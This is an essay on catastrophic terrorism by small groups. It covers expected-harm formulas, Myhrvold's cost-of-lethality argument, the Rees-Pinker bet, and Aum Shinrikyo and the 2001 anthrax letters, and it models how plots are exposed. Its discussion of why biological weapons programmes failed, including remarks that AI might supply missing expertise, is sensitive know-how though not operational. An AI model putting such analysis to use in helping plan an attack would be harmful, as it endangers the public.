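# Catastrophic terrorism by small groups: expected harm, security and privacy

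## How expected harm is calculated, and why small groups matter

Catastrophic terrorism is an attack by people acting without a state that kills far more people than any terrorist attack so far. No such attack has happened, which is the main reason the danger is hard to judge. In *Catastrophic Terrorism*, the former US officials Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998) had in mind attacks that might kill thousands or tens of thousands. By those figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would qualify. In *National Innovation to Combat Catastrophic Terrorism*, Carter (2001) instead defined the term as an attack outside traditional warfare but with "war-scale consequences".

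A few people have always been able to carry out a terrorist attack, but they have usually killed only a few others. Some writers argue that technology is removing this limit, so that a small group, meaning one person or a handful without the resources of a state, could one day kill as many people as an army. If they are right, a society has to judge how serious this danger is, though it has never occurred, and decide how much money and privacy to give up to prevent it. To do that, it needs a way to compare attacks that happen every day with a much deadlier one that may never happen.

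### Deaths in an ordinary year

Any count of terrorism depends on a definition. Researchers for the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks since 1970, look for the threat or use of violence by a non-state actor to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. *Using GTD*, a page from START, the University of Maryland centre that runs the database, gives similar wording for the earliest records. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* adds that the perpetrators must act intentionally. Someone who wanted only to kill as many people as possible might fall outside the definition.

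The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a different database, counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025, in 2,944 attacks. There were 7,714 deaths in 2024, and the institute's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* gives the peak since 2007 as 10,882, in 2015. About 99% of the deaths in 2025 were in countries already in conflict, and 57 were in Western countries.

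Broader counts are much higher. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa amid Shifting Tactics* (2026) counts over 20,000 deaths a year in Africa alone, presumably because it includes fighting that the index excludes. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, a sceptical article from 2018, complain that writers now label as terrorism much civil-war violence that they would once have called insurgency. So "several thousand a year" is a fair but rough summary of the narrower count.

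Death tolls also vary widely between attacks. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, while the Hamas-led attack on Israel in 2023 killed over 1,100. The institute's *What is the Global Terrorism Index?* lists 8,352 deaths from 3,350 attacks in 2023, so the Hamas-led attack accounted for roughly one in eight of that year's deaths. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If attack sizes followed a bell curve around an average of two or three deaths, an attack that killed a thousand people would be practically impossible. Some researchers have fitted one particular heavy-tailed curve, the power law, to the sizes of past attacks.

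### Attempts, success and severity

Expected harm is the average harm per year, taken over a very long run:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph from the American research organisation RAND, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) divide risk in nearly the same way. "Threat" is the chance that somebody attacks a given target in a given way in a given period, "vulnerability" is the chance that such an attack causes damage, and "consequences" are the amount and type of damage. They urged the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. Researchers have since used the formula in work on artificial intelligence, and in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) call it standard.

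Rare attacks can account for most of the expected harm if they could kill enough people. Suppose terrorists make 100 small attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of killing five people. The expected harm is 100 × 0.1 × 5, or 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that once a century someone attempts an attack with a 10% chance of killing a million people. That adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. The rare attempts contribute twenty times as much expected harm as all the small attacks together, although one succeeds only once in a thousand years on average.

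Cheaper technology can act on each factor separately. Lower prices and simpler methods widen the circle of people able to try. Better tools reduce the mistakes that make attempts fail. More powerful means raise the number of deaths from each success. Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound:

| Change to the enormous attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
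|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.02 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts twice as likely to succeed | 0.01 | 20% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many deaths per success | 0.01 | 10% | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| All three changes | 0.02 | 20% | 2,000,000 | 8,000 |

The argument about small groups is mostly about leverage, the harm an attack does relative to the people and money it takes. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia, an average of 7.5 per attacker. Hamas killed far more people in its 2023 attack but used well over a thousand fighters, so its leverage per person was lower. Writers on catastrophic terrorism worry about attacks that combine very few attackers with very many deaths, which neither of these did.

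The factors are probably less independent than the table suggests, and a change that raises one may lower another. For example, a tool easy enough for a novice may attract people who then bungle the attempt, so that attempts rise while the success rate falls. In the RAND scheme, people are a threat only when they have both the intent and the capability to do damage, and cheaper tools don't directly change the number of people who want to kill a million strangers.

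Some evidence suggests that small groups can do disproportionate harm. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people because they attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. A large attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a big one. The Institute for Economics and Peace found that lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the last five years and were three times as likely as groups to carry an attack through.

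Neither finding concerns attacks that kill anywhere near a million people, and an attack on that scale might still need an organisation. Carter and colleagues saw small size as a handicap. They wrote that a group with no state behind it might be "small, feckless, and pathological, too", which gave intelligence agencies an opportunity. Those who are alarmed argue that technology will make small groups more competent, but opinion on how far this has happened is mixed, even within single documents. In an essay printed in the 2026 Institute for Economics and Peace report, Nicolas Stockhammer and Gustav Gustenau write that barriers to sophisticated operations "have dramatically collapsed", but they forecast more attacks with knives and vehicles in Europe up to 2029.

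### Why a quiet record settles so little

Suppose an analyst estimates expected deaths per year in the invented world by averaging the deaths over fifty years. There is about a 95% chance that no enormous attack occurs in that time, in which case the estimate is 50 deaths a year, while the true figure is 1,050. If the attack does occur, the estimate is more than 20,000. The estimate is almost never close to the true figure, because an average of past deaths gives no weight to an enormous attack before it happens and far too much afterwards.

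Fifty years without such an attack rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a constant yearly chance above roughly 6%. If an attack would kill a million people, a 6% yearly chance means 60,000 expected deaths a year, about ten times the present worldwide toll from terrorism. The same fifty years are also consistent with a chance of zero. If technology is changing the odds, the older years are poor evidence about future ones.

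The missing numbers therefore have to come from judgement, which has both underestimated and overestimated the danger. Before September 2001, Carter argued that such attacks could happen even though they never had, and gave the total destruction of the World Trade Center towers as an example. Mueller and Stewart, by contrast, collect predictions that failed. The political scientist Graham Allison judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorist or other means, at 20% a year, which comes to 91% over the eleven years to 2018. No such explosion happened, and Garwin's figure now looks much too high because it implied only a 9% chance of that outcome. A guess of 1% a year would have implied a chance of nearly 90%, so the absence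 of an explosion hardly counts against it.

Mueller and Stewart base their estimate on past deaths. Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after 2001, a yearly risk of around one in 50 million. Critics such as the journalist Justin Fox reply that when deaths follow a heavy-tailed pattern, even fifty years of data may not support a confident prediction. Mueller and Stewart answer that tornado deaths also vary widely, by as much as twenty-fold from year to year, and that nobody thinks this rules out sensible analysis. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that uneven death tolls alone make calculation impossible, but it is weaker against the claim that the causes are changing, because terrorists, unlike tornadoes, can improve their methods. Mueller and Stewart's stronger reply to that second claim is that terrorists have shown remarkably little innovation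 in weapons or methods since 2001.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the same difficulty in practice. It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break down risk. But it found none of the department's methods yet adequate to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested, except those for natural disasters, which recur often enough for analysts to check a model against events.

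Because a single best estimate can be precise and still very probably wrong, Willis and colleagues in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* prefer to run many plausible sets of assumptions and look for the method that leads to the "least egregious errors" across them. *Danger Zone* draws on statistical decision theory to define risk as the average loss that remains after someone has decided what to do, which makes risk a property of an action rather than a place. For a security measure, the useful number is then the difference between expected harm with and without it. This difference is harder to estimate than the danger itself because attackers, unlike storms, may change their plans in response.

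### Deterrence and its limits

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it seem not worth attempting. A government can threaten to punish the attackers afterwards, or it can make success seem very unlikely. Between states, the threat of punishment has an obvious target, because a state has a capital and leaders who want to survive. The threat can fail against a small group because the government may not know who the attackers are, even after the attack, and because they hold no territory and some of them expect to die.

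Carter thought the danger came from groups with messianic or vengeful motives, which "have nothing to lose", and that groups hoping to become legitimate political forces were unlikely to try anything on this scale. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group that kills indiscriminately can lose the local community it depends on for recruits and resources. The risk of losing that support is also a restraint, but a person acting alone may have no such community.

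Carter and colleagues still saw a role for deterrence. They proposed making the development of prohibited weapons a universal crime, like piracy, so that states could prosecute or extradite individuals wherever they found them. They also expected even imperfect border checks to make would-be attackers more afraid of interception. Mueller and Stewart accept that security measures have probably kept terrorists away from military bases and aviation, but they doubt that this explains why attacks in the West are so rare, since a determined person can always pick another target. They think would-be terrorists there are few and mostly incompetent, and that the futility of terrorism may put others off.

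In the formula, deterrence lowers the number of attempts. But the people it fails to deter are likely to include those most willing to kill on a huge scale. In the hypothetical example, deterrence could prevent most of the small attacks and still barely reduce the 1,000 expected deaths from the enormous one.

### Searching for a few people among millions

If threats do not stop such people, a government has to find them first or keep dangerous means out of their hands. Police normally start from evidence of a crime, but prevention on this scale means looking before a crime has happened. Carter and colleagues wanted the US government to have authority to monitor any group that might have both the motive and the means. Carter later called intelligence the most sensitive part of the strategy, because mishandling it could gravely damage civil liberties. The 1998 article warned that the United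 States might also respond to an attack with wider surveillance, detention of suspects and fewer freedoms, so people who care about privacy have some reason to want prevention to work.

The search harms so many innocent people because the base rate of plotters is low. A base rate is how common something is in a population before any test or new evidence. If 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning mass murder, the base rate is one in a million. A test that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still produce about 100,000 false suspects, or a thousand for each real plotter. Investigators would then have to look into the lives of everyone flagged.

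The size of that crowd depends on whom the government checks. Bulk surveillance collects data on everyone, or nearly everyone, without prior suspicion. Targeted screening checks only people who seek a particular product, service or capability. It leaves most of the population alone and, if the product is well chosen, raises the base rate among those it checks, but it gives no information about anybody else.

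## Nathan Myhrvold's argument that mass killing is getting cheaper

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft who runs the patent company Intellectual Ventures, argues in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that a handful of people, perhaps even one, can now kill millions. According to Fortune's *From technology executive to counterterrorism expert* (2013), he wrote most of the paper before 2006 and had no intention of publishing it. Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national security site Lawfare, describes in *Nathan Myhrvold on "Strategic Terrorism"* (2013) how he changed Myhrvold's mind over dinner in Seattle. Lawfare then published the paper.

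### From the Manhattan Project to the small group

Myhrvold argues that for most of history, deadlier weapons cost more. A steel sword took more industry than a bronze one, and the atomic bomb took more than either. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. This expense kept the world fairly safe because very few governments could afford such weapons, and those that could had a country to lose if they used them.

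Myhrvold believes that killing power no longer depends on cost. He writes that the cost of lethality has fallen "many orders of magnitude in just a generation". A fall of three orders of magnitude would cut the cost of a billion-dollar capability to a million dollars. He points to the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer and less stable states, from which terrorists might obtain one, and above all to advances in biology. Phones and the internet also help scattered people recruit, raise money and coordinate. He compares terrorists to nimble start-ups and governments to slow old firms.

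Myhrvold is more pessimistic about deterrence than Carter and colleagues. He points out that some terrorists want to provoke reprisals, because reprisals may turn opinion in their favour. He also argues that if Timothy McVeigh, the American who bombed Oklahoma City in 1995, had attacked a foreign country instead, Americans would have thought it absurd for that country's army to attack his home town. Myhrvold accepts that raids, drone strikes and invasion weakened al-Qaeda and reduced later attacks, but he doubts that they discouraged anyone from trying. He concludes that terrorists have more "usable military power" than any state, since they can use weapons that a state wouldn't dare to. This conclusion depends on his claim about cost, because terrorists must be able to get the weapons.

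Myhrvold thinks governments are badly placed to notice any of this. He compares a bureaucracy to a car with an enormous rear-view mirror and a peephole for a windscreen. Officials can justify spending by pointing to something that has happened, but anyone who plans for a new danger can be accused of speculating. He complains that the official commission on the September 11 attacks mostly recommended ways to prevent the same attack again. Persistent enemies such as Hitler and Stalin forced the United States to build its defence institutions, but he expects terrorists to wait between attacks until people lose interest.

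As a result, he says, money goes to the wrong things, such as having airport screeners confiscate hand lotion. He finds that the American officials working full time on what he calls strategic terrorism are relatively junior and scattered across many agencies. He probably overstates the neglect when he writes that "little, if any" money is available for research on countermeasures to biological attack, since in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for medical countermeasures through Project BioShield. His complaint that nobody is in overall charge is more convincing.

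### Deaths in powers of ten

Myhrvold compares small attacks with enormous ones on a logarithmic scale, like the one for earthquakes. An event's magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. Each extra point means ten times as many deaths, and each extra half point about three times as many. The figures below are his.

| Event | Deaths | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | 2,996 | 3.5 |
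| US murders in 2011 | 14,612 | 4.2 |
| US road deaths in 2011 | 29,757 | 4.5 |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | 90,000 | 5.0 |
| Rwandan genocide | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| First World War | 14,958,886 | 7.2 |
| Second World War | 56,125,262 | 7.7 |

Myhrvold suggests drawing the line between tactical and strategic terrorism at magnitude 5, or 100,000 deaths, and giving the two problems to different organisations. He says one attack of that size would equal 1,000 to 10,000 typical suicide bombings. His claim that it would also kill more people than all the terrorists in history is almost certainly wrong, because at the 2024 rate of 7,714 deaths a year, terrorists kill 100,000 people in thirteen years.

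Even a very rare attack can matter if it is large enough, because each extra point on the scale makes up for a tenfold fall in probability. A magnitude 6 attack once every 334 years would kill as many people, on average, as an attack like September 11 every year. If attacks like September 11 happen only once in fifty years, a magnitude 6 attack once in about 17,000 years would match their expected harm. Myhrvold also thinks that the damage to society grows faster than the number of deaths. He suspects that Americans would hardly notice 10,000 extra road deaths spread over a year, but would react very strongly to 10,000 deaths in one attack.

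But the scale measures only severity. Myhrvold scores each kind of attack by its range of plausible death tolls, from 1.0 to 1.5 for a shooting rampage up to 10 for human extinction, and gives no probabilities. Without them, nobody can tell whether the deadliest attacks deserve most of the money. If attacks become a hundred times rarer with each extra point, the smaller ones do more harm in total. In *I Hope the Government Doesn't Listen to Nathan Myhrvold*, Rofer objected that Myhrvold does not understand what a threat is. In the RAND scheme, for example, a threat requires intent as well as capability, and most of Myhrvold's evidence is about capability.

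Myhrvold does devote a few pages to intent. He argues that terrorists compete for attention and must keep outdoing the last attack, and that groups like al-Qaeda have goals as ambitious as any state's. He also argues that small groups can have crazy goals, and that "the smaller the group, the crazier they may be." This last argument seems the strongest, because it explains why someone might want mass death for its own sake. The argument about attention is weaker. Myhrvold himself observes that suicide bombings keep a cause in the news with modest loss of life, so a group that wants publicity has a reason to carry on with them.

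### Intelligence, pre-emption and civil liberties

In the last chapter, Myhrvold argues that if deterrence fails, and guards at airports and harbours would notice a strategic attack too late, the United States must find the attackers while they are still preparing and strike first. He admits that the Iraq war damaged the reputation of pre-emption, because the American government justified the war with weapons that investigators never found. Most pre-emptive action would be much smaller than a war, so he would accept less certainty before acting. Even so, he thinks the American intelligence agencies of 2013 could not supply information good enough to act on. He wants a bottom-up review of every branch of intelligence, more special forces, a national force able to act inside the United States, and an alliance modelled on NATO that would include Russia and China. He estimates the cost at hundreds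 of billions of dollars.

Myhrvold then weighs civil liberties against the lives that restricting them might save. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Myhrvold thinks the benefits of this principle have outweighed the harm, because criminals are few and each does limited damage. Repealing the Bill of Rights might have prevented at most a few percent of the murders of 2011, saving a few hundred lives, while Americans accepted around 30,000 deaths that year for the freedom to drive. He argues that the tradeoff would have to be reconsidered if ten guilty people could kill millions.

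The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Myhrvold doesn't estimate how much any particular right raises the chance of an attack. Suppose a right raises the yearly chance of a million deaths by one in a thousand. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than Myhrvold's estimate for the whole Bill of Rights. If it raises the chance by one in a million, it adds one expected death a year. The size of the possible attack doesn't show how much safer people would be without that right, which is what matters.

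Myhrvold mocks the defenders of Edward Snowden, who had just revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records. But he also calls the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War shameful and of doubtful use, and says that Americans in a crisis have repeatedly violated rights in ways that did not work. He thinks that how much freedom people will give up depends largely on how competent and fair they believe the government is. He ends by asking how to balance security and freedom, and proposes no particular law.

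### Myhrvold's predecessors and successors

Much of this was already in the 1998 article by Carter and colleagues. They too wanted separate systems for ordinary and catastrophic terrorism, and warned against relying on a White House "czar" with no power. They proposed a National Terrorism Intelligence Center, housed in the FBI, that would combine the active methods of foreign intelligence with police data. To protect civil liberties, the center would have no power to arrest or prosecute, and Congress and the courts would oversee it. Two new military offices would plan for an attack, one to prepare strikes against the attackers and the other to handle the aftermath.

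Myhrvold wants senior people who think about nothing but strategic terrorism. In their 1998 article, Carter and colleagues instead wanted the decisions left to officials who also had other missions to weigh, because most of the equipment and staff would serve several purposes. Myhrvold's plan would keep the subject from being neglected, but people who work on a single danger may be slow to admit that it is small. Some readers thought the 1998 article had already gone too far. A writer in The New York Review of Books said that it went much further than the defence secretary had in "dramatizing threats".

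In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees extended the argument to accidents as well as attacks, and gave civilisation roughly even odds of surviving the century. His friend Myhrvold describes him as believing that there is no hope, which is more pessimistic than Rees's own estimate.

Wittes found the core of Myhrvold's paper "undeniably correct" and noted that it had much in common with a book he was finishing with Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum. In that book, *The Future of Violence* (2015), they argue that new technology lets individuals attack almost anyone from almost anywhere and leaves everyone open to attack. It also spreads the means of defence, so governments have to rely on companies and private citizens for much of their security. Wittes and Blum are less inclined than Myhrvold to see liberty and security as a simple trade-off, since people who live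 in fear of attack are not very free.

### Which cost is falling?

Intellectual Ventures' *The Next Generation of Terrorism* (2013) sums up Myhrvold's message as a fall in the "cost of lethality". The phrase could mean the price of information, of equipment, or of a whole successful attack, including skilled people, failed attempts and the effort of staying hidden. Myhrvold moves between these meanings. In the chapter that makes the claim, he gives a price for the Manhattan Project but none for a modern attack by a small group. His nuclear example is about access, since a stolen bomb may be cheap for the thief but a state still paid to build it.

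Some prices have collapsed. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) notes that the first draft of the human genome came from a project with a $3 billion budget, and that sequencing a genome now costs under $1,000. That is a more than millionfold drop in about twenty years, but only for one laboratory service. Suppose information and equipment make up a fifth of the cost of an attack and skilled work makes up the rest. The attack would still cost 80% as much if the information and equipment became free. Failures also add to the cost. A group that spends $1 million on each attempt and succeeds once in fifty tries spends $50 million per success.

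The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the skill needed to make biological weapons remains hard to acquire. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she studied past weapons programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. She found that much of the scientists' knowledge was tacit: they had learned it by working beside experienced colleagues and could not fully write it down. Teams hold such knowledge collectively, and it fades when they break up. Bad management and secrecy also hindered the programmes, and governments with large budgets and years to work often fell short of their aims. If she is right, readers gain much less ability from a published paper than it seems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Myhrvold presents as a warning, fits her argument fairly well, since it had plenty of money but killed far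 fewer people than it hoped to.

Myhrvold would probably reply that he is worried about a future Unabomber, a lone and brilliant killer who already has scientific training, and not about novices. Rees similarly fears a "deranged loner with biotech expertise". The need for hands-on skill does not stop people who already have it, and their number rises as an industry grows. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both Rees and Pinker, quotes Rees's forecast that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological disaster. Myhrvold could add that suppliers develop products that do what once took skill, so the buyer no longer needs it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from past programmes, so it does not rule this out. But it does suggest that one trained person is a poor substitute for a team, so Myhrvold still has to show that whole attacks are getting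 cheaper.

Artificial intelligence may weaken her argument further. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, compares a manual with a tutor who helps you with each problem, and thinks the difference matters in a laboratory too. A tutor can pass on some of what a manual leaves out. However, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* still judges lone attacks very unlikely because of technical barriers.

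Defences get cheaper as well. Rees and Pinker call the development of Covid-19 vaccines within a year one of science's greatest achievements. Tabarrok argues that AI makes preparing for pandemics more valuable, and preparation helps against natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. Myhrvold would agree about the benefits, since he wants a large research programme for the same reason, but he would say that a cheap defence protects nobody until someone pays for it and puts it in place. Covid supports this point. By Ridley's figures, it had caused about 1.9 million confirmed deaths by December 2020, when few people had been vaccinated, which is a magnitude of 6.3 on Myhrvold's scale.

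Myhrvold ended his paper by forecasting that an attack killing between 100,000 and a million Americans was likely "in the next decade or so". No such attack has happened in the thirteen years since. If "likely" means a better than even chance within ten years, the yearly chance had to be at least 6.7%. At that rate, there is a 41% chance of going thirteen years without such an attack, compared with 88% if the yearly chance is 1%. The absence of an attack is therefore about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is only mild evidence against his forecast.

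### Rees's bet with Pinker

Rees had already bet on a forecast of this kind, staking $1,000 in 2002 on a prediction for the magazine *Wired*. According to *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, his book predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would have killed a million people by 2020. Pinker accepted a slightly different version in 2017, for which the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400. For Rees to win, one event had to cause a million casualties, a looser term than deaths, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Because accidents counted, Rees could win without a terrorist being involved.

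Rees said that he fervently hoped to lose the bet. He argued that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, as in finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of steady gains. Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars have heavy tails, but he thought that people take pessimists more seriously than they deserve, and that the odds are against any specific disaster that has never happened before. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to bring it about, and that mishaps, incompetence, defectors and surveillance tend to wreck complicated plots. Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world. They disagree less than the bet suggests, because the probability can be low, as Pinker argues, while the harm is high, as Rees argues.

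Covid-19 then easily passed the million mark, so the bet depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence. Ridley reports that in 2022 they agreed Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains that they took this test and its deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording had been too vague to settle the bet.

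The test heavily favoured Pinker because an agency that said nothing counted in his favour. Ridley, who believes that the virus came from the laboratory and that Rees deserved to win, went through the list in December 2024. He found that none of the eleven had endorsed a leak and that one no longer existed. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to collect the money, although he thought Rees was probably right and put the chance of a leak at 0.6. He wrote that winning the bet would not settle the scientific question.

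The origin of COVID remains an open question. In *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the subject write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that this is not certain.

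## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

No terrorist group has deliberately killed people on the scale of Covid-19, which killed millions. The group that tried hardest, as far as anyone knows, was Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in March 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax were posted to American journalists and senators, according to the FBI by one man who worked for the government. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes Aum's biological programme and the letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind.

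### A rich cult and a lone insider

Chizuo Matsumoto, who called himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum in 1987. He mixed Buddhism with parts of Hinduism and Christianity and predicted the end of the world. EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* puts peak membership at about 50,000 in the early 1990s, mostly in Japan and Russia. The cult received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers and recruited science graduates. A small inner circle made the weapons, and most members knew nothing about them.

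The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to a Fox News report on later research into the cult. The Japan Times reported that another victim, Sachiko Asakawa, died in 2020 at the age of 56. Counting her, the toll is 14. In an earlier chemical attack, members tried to kill the judges in a commercial dispute involving Aum. The judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died. The biological programme killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and it is still unclear whether it ever produced anything deadly.

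The anthrax letters made 22 people ill, five of whom died. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), the FBI concluded after seven years that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government microbiologist. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, then reviewed the laboratory evidence. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the organism, but found that the science alone could not show where it came from. It also thought the link to material Ivins kept was less conclusive than the government had stated. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that the case rested on the whole investigation, not only the science. The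 review doesn't clear Ivins, but it leaves the best-known example of a lone biological attacker probable rather than certain.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 50,000 members, few of whom knew of the weapons | One, according to the FBI |
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Probably very little of the sender's own |
| Organisation | A secretive cult under one leader | None, apart from the sender's employer |
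| Deaths | 13 or 14 in Tokyo, 8 in the earlier attack | 5 |
| Survivors injured or made ill | Over 6,000 in Tokyo | 17 |

If Ivins sent the letters, they look cheap only because the American government had already paid for the laboratory and his decades of experience.

Neither case is an example of a few people killing very many. Anders Breivik, acting alone with a bomb and guns, killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, about three times as many as died in Aum's two chemical attacks and the letter attacks combined.

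### Two readings of Aum's failure

Sceptics point out that Aum's biological programme failed even though the group had money, buildings, scientists and a leader willing to kill on a huge scale. They argue that hardly any other group could succeed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that a biological attack may be far harder than many had claimed. The argument remains popular. Marshall and Juelich wrote on the security site War on the Rocks in November 2026 that police and security specialists had repeatedly put it to them. On the same site in August, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complained that nightmare scenarios had taken over policy on unconventional weapons.

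Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues questioned people who had run the programme. From 2008, the Japanese authorities let them interview senior cult members in a Tokyo prison, and they also corresponded with former leaders, according to CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the study. They found that the group bungled constantly but carried on. Danzig said that terrorists who fail can seem "almost laughable", but he compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. In their view, Aum made a working chemical weapon through persistent trial and error, and other terrorists are likely to do the same. But they also thought biological weapons were probably much harder to make than chemical ones, which supports Rosenau.

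Marshall and Juelich use these interviews to argue that Aum failed largely because it was badly run. According to the summary of their article in Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026), secrecy kept knowledge from the people who needed it, the hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who did not understand them, and rivalry pushed projects forward before anyone had checked them properly. Marshall and Juelich also doubt that Aum had the right experts. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and left a graduate course in virology unfinished, and he gave important jobs to members with no training in biology. Al-Qaeda had similar trouble. It hoped that hiring a specialist would be quick and cheap, but the microbiologist it found complained that he lacked staff and time, and he wouldn't do laboratory work himself.

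Others who read the Danzig study also blamed the cult's management. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that only luck and "strange internal dynamics" had prevented much greater harm. NTI's more measured *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes the failure about equally to bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups may be less inept.

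This supports the alarming view only to the extent that Aum's bad management was an accident. Some of it probably was, since another cult might have had a better scientist or a leader who listened to him. But any group planning mass murder has to keep secrets, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy also hindered government programmes. Rosenau suggested that cults may be especially unsuited to this work because a paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. The beliefs that lead a group to want mass murder may also make it worse at organising an attack. A competent group like Aum is possible, but competence is probably rarer among such groups than among organisations in general.

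Marshall and Juelich expect artificial intelligence to supply some of the missing expertise and to help groups learn from their failures. Better advice would help less in a group like Aum, where the people making decisions could not judge it.

### How much a few failures can prove

A single failure is weak evidence about how often well-funded groups succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only a success rate above 95%. Suppose someone thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Aum's failure should shift those odds to about two to one in favour of 5%. Aum did try repeatedly, but the same people made each attempt under the same leader, so the extra failures are strong evidence about Aum and much weaker evidence about other groups.

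Failures by other organisations are more informative. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters at its height and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times but never developed one that could kill on a large scale. With Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that makes three large organisations that failed. If the three cases are independent and each group tried seriously, we can rule out a success rate above about 63% with 95% confidence.

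The sceptics are therefore right that money and determination don't guarantee success. But three failures are too few to distinguish a low success rate from a very low one. The chance of all three failing is 51% if such groups succeed 20% of the time, and 97% if they succeed 1% of the time. The evidence favours the lower rate by less than two to one, but expected harm is twenty times greater at the higher rate. Marshall and Juelich say that analysts can no longer treat past failures as evidence that such groups will fail again. That goes too far in the other direction, because the failures are still weak evidence.

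### Group size and detection

All three were large organisations, and a large plot is hard to keep secret. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, says that "too many terrorists spoil the plot". An article on the insurance site PropertyCasualty360 explains that each new member brings more friends, relatives and online contacts, any of whom might lead the police to the plot through an informant, an intercepted message or a tip-off. The article says the chance of stopping someone who acts almost alone may be only one in four.

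If each member independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with n members stays secret with probability 0.95^n. The table below also shows the result for a 25% chance per member, the article's figure for a lone attacker.

| Members | Risk of exposure at 5% each | Risk of exposure at 25% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% |
| 5 | 23% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.7% |

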